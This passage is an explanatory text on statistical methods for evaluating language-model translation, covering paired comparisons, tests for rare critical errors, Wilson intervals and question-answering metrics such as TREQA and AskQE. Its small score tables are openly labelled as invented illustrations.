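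The best protection against remembered translations is to test on a text with no published translation, such as Galen's drug book. Enciphered languages and the artificial ones that Petty and colleagues generated are safer still, because no training text contains them. As a similar precaution, *OWL* (2025), a study of how well models remember famous books, searched the internet and a large online library to find languages into which nobody had translated the books, then made its own machine translations as controls.

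### Comparing passages in pairs

Passages differ enormously in difficulty, and this variation can hide the effect of context. The remedy is to compare each passage with itself. These six passages have invented scores:

| Passage | Without context | With context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 98 | +1 |
| 2 | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| 3 | 90 | 93 | +3 |
| 4 | 82 | 85 | +3 |
| 5 | 70 | 75 | +5 |
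| 6 | 55 | 59 | +4 |
| Average | 81.3 | 84.3 | +3.0 |

The two columns come from the same passages, so only the last column matters, and its standard error is about 0.6. If they came from different passages, the standard error of the three-point difference would be about 9 points, and the improvement could easily be chance.

A simple test is to count how many passages improved. If context made no difference, each passage would be equally likely to improve or get worse, and all six would move in the same direction only 2 times in 64 (p = .031). Six is the smallest number of passages that can reach the usual threshold of .05, because with five the p-value is .0625 even if all of them improve.

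#### Repeated translations

A single translation of each passage can mislead. Suppose a model names a plant correctly in 60% of attempts, with or without added context. With one attempt per prompt, there is a 24% chance that only the translation with context names it correctly (0.6 × 0.4). It is safer to translate each passage several times under each condition and compare the average results.

Ten translations of one recipe count as one passage, because they all depend on the same few plants. To avoid counting repeated tests of one word as separate evidence, Wu, Court and Elsner used a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much each word and each language model tends to raise or lower the results.

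#### Rare critical errors

Critical errors matter most, but measuring them takes the most passages because they are rare. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers how many errors they would tolerate in texts of different lengths. They focused on minor errors partly because more serious ones occur too rarely to give reliable statistics.

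Suppose 10% of passages have a critical error without context and 5% have one with it. Only passages that change between the two conditions are informative. In the invented results below, context removes the critical errors from some passages and introduces them in others:

| Passages | Critical errors removed | Critical errors introduced | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 3 | .23 |
| 200 | 16 | 6 | .05 |
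| 400 | 32 | 12 | Below .01 |

Even halving the rate would be hard to detect with 100 passages. The calculation counts passages instead of errors because critical errors cluster, as they did in Galen's drug book.

Finding no critical errors in a small test is weak evidence of safety. Gladkoff and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible error rates and works better than the usual formula when errors are rare. If none of 20 passages has a critical error, the true rate could be as high as 16%. With none in 200 passages, the upper limit falls to about 2%.

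Few people can afford to have experts mark that many passages in full. Twenty 200-word passages, each translated twice under each of four conditions, come to 32,000 words. A cheaper method is to list the dangerous terms in advance and check only their translations, across many more passages. Wu, Court and Elsner automated this with a list of acceptable English translations for each noun. This method doesn't check the rest of the sentence, so a smaller set of passages still needs full marking.

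### Asking questions of the translation

Another approach is to test whether a reader of the translation would learn the same facts as a reader of the source. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, automated this in a method called TREQA:

1. A language model writes questions about the source, a reference translation or both. It may also see the translations under test, so that it can ask about points where they differ.
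2. A model answers each question from the translation alone, and again from the source or reference.
3. A scoring program rates how closely the two answers match, and the average is the translation's score.

For the earlier sentence about telling a male crow from a female one, a question might be "Which bird's sex is hard to tell?" The answer is "crow" according to the source and "pigeon" according to the faulty translation. This error makes the whole answer wrong, whereas in BLEU it was one word among nine.

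Fernandes and colleagues tested how often the method agreed with experts about which of two translations was better. They used 180 pairs of paragraphs from novels, translated into English. Guessing would give 50%:

| Method | With a reference | Source only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 52.2% | — |
| COMET | 62.2% | 46.1% |
| XCOMET | 61.7% | 55.6% |
| GEMBA-MQM, a language model that marks errors | — | 40.6–55.0% |
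| TREQA | 58.3–65.0% | 43.9–57.8% |

The ranges cover results from different language models and, for TREQA, from versions where the question writer did or didn't see the translations. TREQA's best result with a reference, the best of six attempts, beats COMET's by only five pairs out of 180. On a second set, which compared human translations with Google's, the best version of GEMBA-MQM did better than every version of TREQA for all three languages. The experts' preferences may reflect style, so agreement with them doesn't measure accuracy alone.

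The question writer can also introduce a bias. When given the translations, it often copied its "correct" answers from the first one, and accuracy fell below chance when the worse translation came first. Having a separate model answer the questions again from the source or reference reduced the problem. A test of added context should still shuffle the order of the translations, or the condition that always comes first may gain an advantage.

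*AskQE* (2025) adapts the idea for people who can't read the target language. A model writes questions from the source sentence and a list of the separate facts in it. A program translates the translation back into the source language, and the model answers the questions once from the source and once from the back-translation. A mismatch between the answers suggests an error, though the method can miss the same errors that back-translation misses.

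Questions based only on the source also tend to miss additions. If a translation adds that LG released its phone in Berlin, the question writer would not think to ask where. A model writing the questions, like any model judge, may also misread the same rare word as the translator. An expert can avoid such misreadings by writing the questions from the source before seeing any translations, with at least one question for every ingredient and dose.
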